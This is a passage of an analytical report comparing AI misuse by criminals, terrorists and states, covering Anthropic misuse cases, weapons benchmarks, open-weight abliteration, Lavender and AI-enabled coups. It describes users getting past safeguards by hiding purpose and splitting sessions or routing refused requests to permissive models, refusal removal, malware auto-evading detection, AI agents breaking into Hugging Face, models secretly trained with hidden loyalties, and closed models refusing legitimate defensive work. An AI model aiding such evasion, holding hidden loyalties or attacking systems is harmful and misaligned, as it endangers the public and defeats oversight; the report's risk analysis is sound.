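Skill also spreads without AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023, according to CSIS figures cited by Kempkey and colleagues. Most of that growth came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. News reports have since described cartel operatives joining Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, but the attacks had multiplied well before those reports appeared. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far. A chatbot is therefore likely to add less for a cartel that can hire an experienced drone pilot than for a lone attacker without such contacts.

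### Extortion and fraud

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed public record of how criminals use a leading model. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Except in one case of model copying, the offenders used weaker models than Anthropic's best.

Several of them appear to have been affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for access credentials that developers had left in the code. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the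 attackers used one stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

A lone hacktivist did comparable damage, attacking 42 organisations connected with European politics and breaking into at least 14. The hacktivist also built a search engine that let anyone look up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. It held tens of millions of records, including national health identifiers. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the customers paid for it and the traffic appeared to be theirs.

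Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It found similar methods in a Russian state espionage campaign, and concludes that criminals and state hackers now differ more in intent than in sophistication. The attacks relied mostly on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. AI let each attacker make more attempts and probably succeed more often, but the damage from a successful break-in stayed much the same. People directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions, so an attack's degree of autonomy is a poor guide to its severity.

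The evidence that Claude made these attackers more capable is strong but not experimental. Anthropic could see what they did with Claude but could only estimate what they would have managed without it. ShinyHunters, for example, was already stealing data on a large scale. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they don't show how common such campaigns are.

Fraud shows more clearly how much labour AI can replace. A studio in China used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 people on a network of dating apps, and over two weeks in April 2026 these fake people exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio would have needed about 170 workers to do this without AI, if each wrote 1,000 messages a day. It did recruit some people, mainly for jobs the model couldn't do, such as live video calls.

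### Rockets, drones and improvised bombs

Weapons need hardware as well as code, so they are a better test of how far AI can take a group without an army's resources. Anthropic describes a cell in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic design. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the members got others through by hiding the purpose of the work and splitting it across sessions.

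The cell eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members were using Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation tools that could run offline without Claude.

The case shows AI replacing engineers, who are scarce in a place like northern Yemen, and shortening the time between a failure and the next attempt. It doesn't show that the cell built a better rocket than it could have without AI. Anthropic does not name the group, but Antonia Juelich, who researches how armed groups use AI, identifies it as the Houthis in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security Newswire. The Houthis govern much of northern Yemen and have fired long-range missiles for years with Iranian support. If Juelich is right,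 the cell had backing that few other non-state groups could match.

Anthropic's other five conventional-weapons cases come from China and Russia, and most involve people working for defence industries or selling to them. They include a proposal for an anti-torpedo system, software for planning attacks on air defences, and a purchasing manager who looked for ways round European export controls. The case closest to a private venture is a small freelance team in Russia that wrote software for a swarm of explosive drones that would choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. The freelancers claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this.

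All the teams developing weapons, including the one in Yemen, already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Their cases are good evidence that AI speeds up capable people, but they don't show what it can do for beginners.

Evidence about less technical fighters comes from northeast Nigeria, where Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described both of the group's major factions using AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews of past missions. Their tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Juelich writes that the group has used AI since 2023, including to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier and learn to arm drones. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy."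 Some requests, such as how to jump a motorcycle across a trench, would have passed any filter as harmless.

If the commander is right, a chatbot can replace some of the dangerous practice that has always limited bomb-makers. The interviews can't establish how much, because they rely on memory and there was no comparable group without AI. Boko Haram was also among the world's deadliest armed groups long before 2023. Still, the interviews suggest that jihadists use AI for more than propaganda. Extremists outside Nigeria use it too, and DW reports that some on the messaging app Telegram have traded prompts and shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

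### Testing the models directly

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic also tried to measure how well models can find people and guide weapons. It compared several versions of Claude with open-weight models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

In the account-linking test, models had to work out which social-media accounts belonged to the same person. Anthropic generated 200 tasks about fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, and varied the number of accounts and the strength of the clues. It scored the answers by F1, which penalises both missed and false links. Claude Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the people in the scenario hid more carefully. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which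 would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

In a second test, models had to work out where 6,000 photographs from the image site Flickr were taken, without searching the web or reading location data in the files. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, and nearly a quarter of its guesses fell within one kilometre of the right place. Anthropic compared this with results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from street-level images. The top 0.01 percent of players had a median error of 151 kilometres. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could move around in them. Even so, such a model could give ordinary criminals a skill they otherwise lack, and a stalker may need only one good guess.

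The drone-guidance test was a simulation. Each launch began with a small drone in the air, 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that Anthropic had marked in the first camera frame. The model wrote software to follow the vehicle and fly into it, then received the flight data and could revise its code before the next launch. Each model had five trials in each of nine settings, with 12 launches per trial. The main results for this test and for the photographs were as follows.

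| Model | Median photo error | Hits on a parked, highly visible car | Hits on that car at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

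When the car's colour blended in with the surroundings, only Opus 5's software hit it, on 8 percent of launches. No model consistently solved the settings with camouflage, decoys or a driver trying to escape. Kimi K3 did better at dropping a simulated payload, which landed within five metres of a stationary target on 83 percent of flights and within five metres of a slowly moving one on 53 percent. But its software missed by more than 100 metres when Anthropic jammed or faked the satellite navigation signal, a common defence in Ukraine.

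It is hard to judge from these scores how dangerous the models are. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, and the models did not have to deal with hardware faults such as a badly soldered motor. But the hit rate includes early launches, when the model was still debugging its code, so the finished software may perform better than the average. The models also worked without the internet or human help. Anthropic therefore considers the results a minimum for what people could achieve with these models. It did not measure how much the models add to what people can already do, and did not run the drone tests with human engineers for comparison. A militia that can already fly a drone into a parked car by hand gains nothing from software that does it 15 percent of the time, though it might gain from software that keeps working when jamming cuts off the pilot.

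### Biological weapons

A biological attack could kill far more people than a drone, but there is much less evidence about biological misuse. Anthropic's five biology cases involve working scientists, mostly on research linked to state institutions, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. One group wanted help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Another researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The other three cases concerned a grant application on poxviruses, a collection of animal venoms for drug design, and the redesign of toxins. Each project could have a legitimate medical purpose, but could also produce knowledge useful to a weapons programme.

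The uplift varied by case. Anthropic's filters limited the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. For the poxvirus application, Opus 5 produced the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan in about an hour. That would save any laboratory a good deal of work, but the applicant already had access to a high-containment facility. Terrorists would first have to find such a laboratory, so the cases are weak evidence about them.

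Controlled trials give a better idea of how much AI helps people who start with less. In early 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND asked teams to plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* reports no significant difference in how viable the plans were. But in a trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people with the model scored 63 percent on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25 percent for people with only the internet.

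A good plan does not ensure a successful experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial by the research group Active Site, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, with some randomly given access to language models. The tasks were harmless but resembled steps in producing a virus. Only 5.2 percent of the people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out either a modest handicap or a substantial advantage.

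The trials suggest that AI gave beginners useful written knowledge before it gave them much of the practical skill that Aum lacked. But they tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurances about its current models. A trial of newer models could produce different results, especially if its participants already had some laboratory training.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 model had already done by then. The experts expected safeguards on models combined with compulsory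 screening of synthetic DNA orders to bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent.

An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths averages at least 1,200 additional deaths a year. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) links more than 70 deaths in total to the public cases it has found in which AI acted as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. The comparison is very rough, because the forecast covers more than terrorism and rests on judgement about something that has never happened, and the attackers in the known cases might have killed people without AI. Even so, it shows that a rare disaster can account for more expected deaths in a year than all the recorded cases together, even if the experts' estimate is ten times too high.

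### The dispute over open weights

The case for restricting open-weight models depends on how easily people can remove their safeguards. In a process called abliteration, a user finds and cancels the pattern inside a model that makes it refuse harmful requests. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, has tested how this changes models' responses to requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes its larger test, in which three in five of more than 130 models failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall. Ordinary open and closed models scored about the same, but every abliterated model failed. Abliteration lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 97 to about 3.

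The similar scores for ordinary models weaken the idea that closed models are inherently safe. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got usable attack-planning information out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok within 12 hours of testing each (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*). IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes, though, that the investigators made no controlled comparison with an ordinary web search. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark has a related weakness, since it measures whether a model gives an answer, not whether anyone could act on it. But in its July pilot of 27 models, Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of the responses went beyond what a web search easily finds.

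The developer of a closed model can respond to misuse. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, told the Harvard Gazette (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026) that refusal training, monitoring of conversations and action against suspicious users are quite strong in combination. With a downloaded model, only the refusal training remains, and removing it costs a few thousand dollars at most. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about such an attack. To count as major, it would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Casper expects it to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, and thinks the risk could become credible within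 months or a year or two, if it isn't already.

So far, though, most documented criminal use has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. CBS News also reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using models, apart from one extremist chatbot. That can't be true of AI in general, given the Boko Haram interviews and the more than 30 cases in Tech Against Terrorism's own tracker. The finding may apply only to the models the group was testing.

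Even the narrower finding is less reassuring than it looks, because companies such as Anthropic can detect and publicise misuse of their own services, while no company monitors the models people run on their own laptops. Criminals may prefer closed models, which are better and need no setup, but investigators would find more cases involving closed models even if criminals used open ones just as often. Blocking people on closed models can also push them to other models. The developer behind the chikungunya case built a system that sent requests to a more permissive competitor if Claude would refuse them.

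In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, they accepted that the risks are real, but argued that open models make it easier for outsiders to find and fix flaws. They also argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face investigated with Chinese open-weight models because closed ones misclassified the work as an attack and refused to help.

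Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

The companies' argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. Even there, a bank with its own security team will benefit more than a small hospital that takes months to install an update. The argument is much weaker for bombs and pathogens, since giving potential victims the same model does little to protect them. Their protection depends on controls over materials, DNA synthesis screening and the police.

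Tech Against Terrorism proposes that developers make open models harder to abliterate, or strip of their refusals, and that public repositories decline to host abliterated versions. It doesn't want to ban open models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objects that some of its recommendations are incompatible with open research, and that an abliterated model isn't necessarily harmful, because refusals also block legitimate work. Removing abliterated models from one site would also do little about copies elsewhere. Abliterated versions of popular models usually appear within three days of release.

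Another option is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Casper recommends filtering much of the research on biological hazards out of training data. Abliteration, which can stop a model refusing, can't restore knowledge the model never had. An attacker would have to find the missing material and train it back in, which takes some of the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. Filtering would also deprive legitimate virologists of a useful assistant. It is harder to apply to hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws has most of what it needs to exploit them.

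## Deliberate harm by states, and how the two compare in numbers

Filtered training data and account bans may slow a lone attacker, but they do little to stop a government. A government can hire virologists instead of relying on a chatbot, train its own model, or order a domestic company to hand one over. It also already has an air force, tax revenue, records on everyone in the country, and police who can legally detain people.

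Governments also write the law, which makes their misuse of AI harder to define. A government that outlaws a peaceful opposition party can use AI to hunt its members without breaking its own laws. The test of misuse by states therefore has to be international law, chiefly human rights law and, in wartime, international humanitarian law. But this test has gaps. For example, international law has no general ban on spying, so some very damaging state hacking may not count as misuse.

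### Surveillance at home and espionage abroad

The cost of labour used to limit how closely a government could watch its people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers for a country of 16 million, and somebody still had to open each letter and listen to each tape. A language model can do much of that work, and Anthropic's account-linking test suggests it can do it far faster than a person.

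Repression doesn't require the newest models, though. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that connected police in Xinjiang to a central surveillance platform. The platform flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity, and officers then investigated them and sent some to detention camps. Much of the logic was simple, such as telling police to investigate a driver who was not the car's registered owner. Rules like these produce long lists of suspects for officers to investigate one by one. A model that can read someone's messages and summarise years of records would shorten that job. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents among the uses of Claude that the company disrupted.

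Israel has used surveillance of Gaza's whole population to plan military operations. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a tool that reportedly tracked more than a million mobile phones to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 blocks. Officers told journalists that these estimates informed what the army could do in an area and which weapons it would use. The tool relied partly on phone masts, which locate a phone only roughly. Israel had also cut off the electricity, so many people couldn't charge their phones and could be wrongly counted as having left. The army has since set up large-scale facial recognition in Gaza, according to the Lieber Institute at West Point.

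Death counts are a poor measure of the harm surveillance does to the people living under it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class AI-enabled authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe from which societies could still recover, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk. A country could move from the first to the second if surveillance became good enough to stop people organising against their rulers.

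Governments also spy on foreigners, and Anthropic's report describes one such campaign. Anthropic calls the hackers GTG-20006 and considers their methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. Its attribution matches public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms companies.

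Hackers normally have to build new tools once security companies learn to recognise the old ones. GTG-20006 automated this work. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt the code until the products missed it again. Other automated workflows registered web addresses, sent deceptive emails and identified recipients who fell for them. The people involved stepped in mostly to revise the agents' instructions.

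The hackers broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi and redirected guests to their own servers to try to trick them into installing malware. They linked their own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts and turned off read receipts so the victims wouldn't notice them copying conversations. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. They also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out its design, parts and suppliers. While a criminal could have demanded a ransom for that kit, a state at war with Ukraine can use it to improve its own drones or defeat Ukrainian ones.

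Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, evade new detections faster than defenders can deploy them. No one can tell from this case how much these hackers would have achieved without Claude. A state intelligence service already employs skilled people, so AI probably added more speed and volume than skill. The hackers also used a commercial American product against its maker's rules, which means the civilian spread of AI helped a state.

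### Lavender and the rules for using it

Israel's use of Lavender is the best-known case of AI targeting under permissive rules, although most of the evidence about it comes from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published their account in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister site, Local Call. The officers said that Lavender ranked everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to be a militant, and that the army treated people above a certain score as targets. Lavender marked about 37,000 people, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*.

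Human Rights Watch used a presentation and a book by two Israeli officers to infer how such a system probably works. Engineers give an algorithm data on people the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group, and unlabelled data on everyone else. The algorithm finds traits that the suspects share and looks for them in the wider population. Someone might score higher for belonging to the same chat group as a suspect, or for often changing phones or addresses. In a war, many people change both because they have lost their homes. Officers choose the score at which a person becomes a target, and if they lower it, the list grows longer but the evidence about the added people is weaker.

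According to Abraham's report, as quoted by Longreads (2024), the army knew that Lavender made what it regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases. One source said that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. If that error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. A single officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, while spending an hour on each would have taken more than 18 years.

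The rules about bystanders may have done more harm than the errors. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* reports that the army systematically bombed suspects in their family homes and allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant and hundreds in a strike on a senior commander. If a strike killed its target and 15 bystanders, 15 of the 16 dead (93.8 percent) would be civilians even if Lavender never made a mistake. With a 10 percent error rate, the average would be 15.1 of 16, or 94.4 percent. The limit was a maximum, and presumably many strikes killed fewer people, but a better algorithm would have saved very few civilians in strikes that came close to it.

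The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people the army may attack. It said that analysts must verify each target independently, that officers assess the expected civilian harm for each strike, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

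That last denial is hard to reconcile with the presentation that Human Rights Watch examined. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said that the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or based on the same technology, but it couldn't document when or where the army has used these tools in the current war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems.

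Whether Lavender's mistakes were accidents or misuse depends on whose account is right. If analysts checked each name properly and still got some wrong, the resulting deaths were accidents. If commanders knew that one name in ten was wrong and let officers approve names in 20 seconds, they knowingly accepted unlawful harm, since the laws of war presume that people are civilians when there is doubt. Military discipline would then have made matters worse, because officers were applying the policy their superiors had set.

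### Seizing power without soldiers' consent

The public knows about Lavender because some of the people who worked with it talked to a journalist. People can also refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could free leaders from relying on people who might do so.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer the country and workers to keep the economy going. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots and drones replaced those soldiers and obeyed one person, that person could seize power without having to persuade anyone to help.

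Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to reach that point. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey presidential orders, and engineers might train it to follow both the law and the leader without settling which takes priority. The head of an AI company could secretly make a model loyal to him or her, then have that model build the same loyalty into its successors, including those the army later buys. Someone with far better hacking AI than everyone else could take over robots the army had already deployed. A small group might use AI to design and manufacture its own weapons in secret, with no human workers who could expose it.

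None of this would require control of the whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten took power in Ghana. But these small forces depended on the rest of the army not intervening. A plotter with a few battalions of robots would have to worry about every human unit nearby and the people who supply fuel and spare parts.

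Armies also have their own reasons to prevent this. They can test systems for hidden loyalties, buy from several suppliers, and make sure no one person commands enough machines to take over. Davidson and colleagues recommend the last two measures, but worry that a war or an arms race would push governments to deploy first and test later. If one company were far ahead, it might be the only one able to inspect its product.

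A would-be dictator who replaced an army with AI systems would also have to trust them, and might lose power to systems like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Davidson and colleagues accept that AI with hidden goals of its own could help with a coup and then take control. That danger would deter a cautious leader, but perhaps not one who already faced prison or defeat.

The paper doesn't estimate how many leaders would try. It appeared in April 2025 and concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategic planning, as well as robots that can fully replace soldiers. AI has advanced much since then, but no country has replaced its ground forces with robots. The argument therefore supports caution about how armies automate, but we can't yet derive a probability from it. It also applies to civilians, since Davidson and colleagues think that secret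 loyalties are most likely to come from company leaders.

### How many people states and other groups kill

Death counts from before AI was widespread in war give at least a starting point for comparing the numbers. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to *UCDP* (2026), a summary from Uppsala University's Uppsala Conflict Data Program. About 76,500 of them died in one-sided violence, the programme's term for deliberate attacks on civilians. Rustad's *Conflict Trends* (2026) uses the same data and reports that governments killed almost 5,900 of these civilians. Terrorism killed 5,582 people in 2,944 incidents that year, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026).

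| Killings in 2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Battle deaths in conflicts that involve a state | about 153,000 |
| One-sided violence by armed groups | about 70,600 |
| Fighting between armed groups | about 14,500 |
| One-sided violence by governments | about 5,900 |
| Terrorism (a separate count that overlaps with the others) | 5,582 |

States took part in the conflicts that caused most of these deaths, but much of that killing was lawful combat. Governments killed about as many people in deliberate attacks on civilians as terrorists did, while armed groups of all kinds killed 12 times as many. Most of those victims died in Sudan, where a paramilitary alliance massacred civilians after it captured the city of El Fasher. The alliance's main force, the Rapid Support Forces, was once part of the Sudanese state and fights much like an army, so its record is weak evidence of what a lone attacker with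 a chatbot might do.

The figure of 5,900 is a low estimate of unlawful killing by states. It includes massacres in Syria and the killing of protesters after Tanzania's election, which Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala programme singled out on Arizona Public Radio (2026). But the programme counts civilians killed in attacks on military targets as battle deaths, even if the attack was disproportionate, and it leaves out killings in state custody. ACLED, which also tracks political violence, attributes 59 percent of civilian deaths in 2025 to non-state groups and mobs, which leaves up to 41 percent for state forces. In the Uppsala data, governments account for under 8 percent of one-sided violence.

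The choice of year matters even more. One-sided violence killed 14,200 people in 2024 and more than five times as many in 2025, mainly because of Sudan. In 1994 Rwanda's government organised a genocide that killed at least half a million people. Spread over the 37 years from 1989 to 2025, those deaths alone average more than 13,500 a year, over twice the number of people terrorism killed in 2025.

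A state's capacity to use biological weapons can far exceed its use of them. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the agency that ran much of the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that more than 60,000 people worked on it in the late 1980s. The Soviet Union had by then joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Yet the programme is not known to have killed anyone in a deliberate attack after the country joined, and its worst known toll came from an accidental leak at Sverdlovsk. Japan did use biological weapons in the 1930s and 1940s, when its army's Unit 731 experimented on prisoners and spread plague and cholera in Chinese towns. Estimates of the dead vary widely, with the highest in the hundreds of thousands.

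Non-state groups have attempted biological attacks with far smaller means. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts failed. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon, which made 751 people ill and killed none. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent them, which would mean the attack drew on a state's laboratory and training.

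### What past rates can predict

These records are a reasonable guide to how often people try to kill on a large scale and to what they could do with the means they had, but a much worse guide to what happens once AI supplies a skill the attackers lacked. They also measure total harm, so they can't be used to work out how much AI adds to it.

A record without disasters is especially hard to interpret. No non-state group has killed 100,000 people with a biological weapon in the 80 years since the Second World War. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic were 0.3 percent without highly capable AI and 1.5 percent with it. These estimates covered accidents as well as attacks, but 80 years without such an attack would be consistent with either figure. The probability of that record would be about 79 percent if the annual chance of an attack were 0.3 percent,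 and about 30 percent (0.985⁸⁰) if it were 1.5 percent. Kempkey and colleagues give a similar warning about the Cold War, when no proxy war turned into a great-power war. They attribute this to constant and sometimes barely successful management of a high risk.

### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how the ranking of states and weaker actors can change. Suppose each of ten capable states begins a campaign of unlawful killing once a decade on average. Half of the campaigns succeed, and each success kills 10,000 people. There are also 1,000 weak actors, each of whom attempts a mass-casualty attack once a decade. Only 1 percent of those attacks succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. Multiplying attempt rate, success rate and severity, then adding up the actors, gives the expected deaths without AI:

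**States: 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 deaths a year**

**Weak actors: 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1,000 deaths a year**

Now suppose that everyone gets AI. States already succeed half the time, so their success rate rises only to 60 percent and their total to 6,000. If *p* is the weak actors' new success rate, their total is 100,000 × *p*, which equals the states' total when *p* is 6 percent.

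If we count only the deaths that AI has added, the two groups are equal at a much lower *p*. AI has added 1,000 deaths a year to the states' total and 100,000 × (*p* − 0.01) to the weak actors', which also comes to 1,000 when *p* is 2 percent.

| Weak actors' success rate with AI | Their deaths per year | Deaths that AI adds | Who kills more | Whose total AI raises more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0 | States | States |
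| 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | States | Equal |
| 4% | 4,000 | 3,000 | States | Weak actors |
| 6% | 6,000 | 5,000 | Equal | Weak actors |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | Weak actors | Weak actors |

Between 2 and 6 percent, states still kill more people than weak actors do, but AI has added more deaths to the weak actors' total. So two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about which route is worse, if one was comparing total harm and the other the harm added by AI.

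The crossover also depends on the other inputs. If leaders who no longer needed soldiers' consent began campaigns twice as often, the states' total would rise to 12,000 deaths, 7,000 of them added by AI. The weak actors' success rate would have to reach 8 percent to match that increase, or 12 percent to match the states' total. If only one weak actor in ten used AI, the success rate of those who did would have to reach 11 percent, instead of 2, to match the states' original increase. A small chance of a much deadlier attack would lower the crossover. If one successful attack in a thousand killed a million people instead of 1,000, the average death toll per successful attack would roughly double, and the two totals would be equal at a success rate of 3 percent instead of 6. The example counts only deaths and leaves out the harm of living under surveillance or a dictatorship, which would add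 mostly to the harm done by states.

The most uncertain input is how often weak actors succeed at the deadliest attacks. Past behaviour gives some idea of how often states kill civilians and how many they kill, and police records of failed plots give some idea of how often weak actors try. But so few of the deadliest attacks have succeeded that nobody can reliably estimate the success rate, even before accounting for AI.

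Laboratory trials still leave a wide range. Active Site's trial suggested that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4. An attack takes several steps. If it took three, and AI independently raised the chance of completing each by that factor, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high. Across the trial's plausible range, it would be between 0.4 and 18 times as high. In the worked example, doubling the weak actors' success rate is enough to match the states' uplift, and the trial is compatible with a much smaller or much larger effect.

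## Escalation to war

The worked example counted only people killed in the attacks themselves. A war that follows an attack, or a false report of one, could kill many more, and AI might help to start such a war in several ways. A warning system could report an attack that isn't happening, and an AI adviser could tend to recommend force. Automated weapons on opposing sides could react to each other too fast for people to intervene. A government could also fear that its rival can find and destroy its nuclear forces, and decide to use them while it still has them.

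### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and because ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarm.

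Petrov could only pass a warning up the chain, and his superiors would still have had to believe it and act on it, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes too far. But in the few minutes he had, he applied knowledge that the alarm didn't contain. A program that only classifies satellite images could not have argued, as he did, that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. A current language model probably could have, if someone had connected it to the warning system and asked it to assess the alarm.

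US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, according to a count cited by Kempkey and colleagues. Staff had to assess each one before ruling it out.

Even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. If, for illustration, the chance of an attack on any given day were one in a million and the system raised a false alarm on one day in a thousand, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about one in a hundred would be real. That would be a great improvement, but the people on duty would also get less practice at doubting the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people over-rely more on automation that is always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varies.

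### Machines reacting to machines

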